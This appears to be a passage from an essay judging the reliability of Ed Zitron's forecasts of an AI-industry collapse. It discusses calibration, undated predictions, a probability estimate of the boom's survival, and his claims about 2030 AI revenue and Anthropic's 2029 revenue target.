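A forecaster who is 99% sure of every prediction but right only 70% of the time scores worse than one who always says 50%. Zitron rarely gives probabilities, so nobody can calculate his score. But readers should treat his certainty as part of his style rather than as evidence that he is right.

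Some of Zitron's forecasts were almost certain to come true. He once wrote that OpenAI would either collapse within two years or raise much more money. OpenAI was already expecting large losses, so it would have to raise money or close. It raised the money, so Luu does not count the forecast as wrong, but he gives Zitron no credit for it.

Luu also found that Zitron made fewer dated predictions after November 2025. Zitron said that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time" and that he would rather describe what a collapse would look like. That is fair, since bubbles are hard to time, but it means that his forecast can never clearly fail.

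An undated forecast still becomes less credible as time passes without the event, especially if the forecaster thought it was likely to happen soon. If the boom had a 50% chance of collapsing each year, it would have had only about a 15% chance of lasting from March 2024 to December 2026. If the yearly chance of collapse was 10%, it would have had a 75% chance of lasting that long. The boom's survival is therefore strong evidence against the imminent collapse that Zitron predicted in 2024, but only weak evidence against a slower risk that could still end the boom in 2028 or 2030.

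Zitron did name one date in June 2026, when he wrote that AI needed "$3 trillion or more in revenue by end of 2030". He did not make clear whether he meant yearly or cumulative revenue, and the yearly figure would be several times harder to reach. In the same article he made a more testable claim, that Anthropic must reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for its computing. To get there from its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by a little under 40% a year. Anthropic has signed far larger contracts since the article, so $174 billion a year might no longer be enough.
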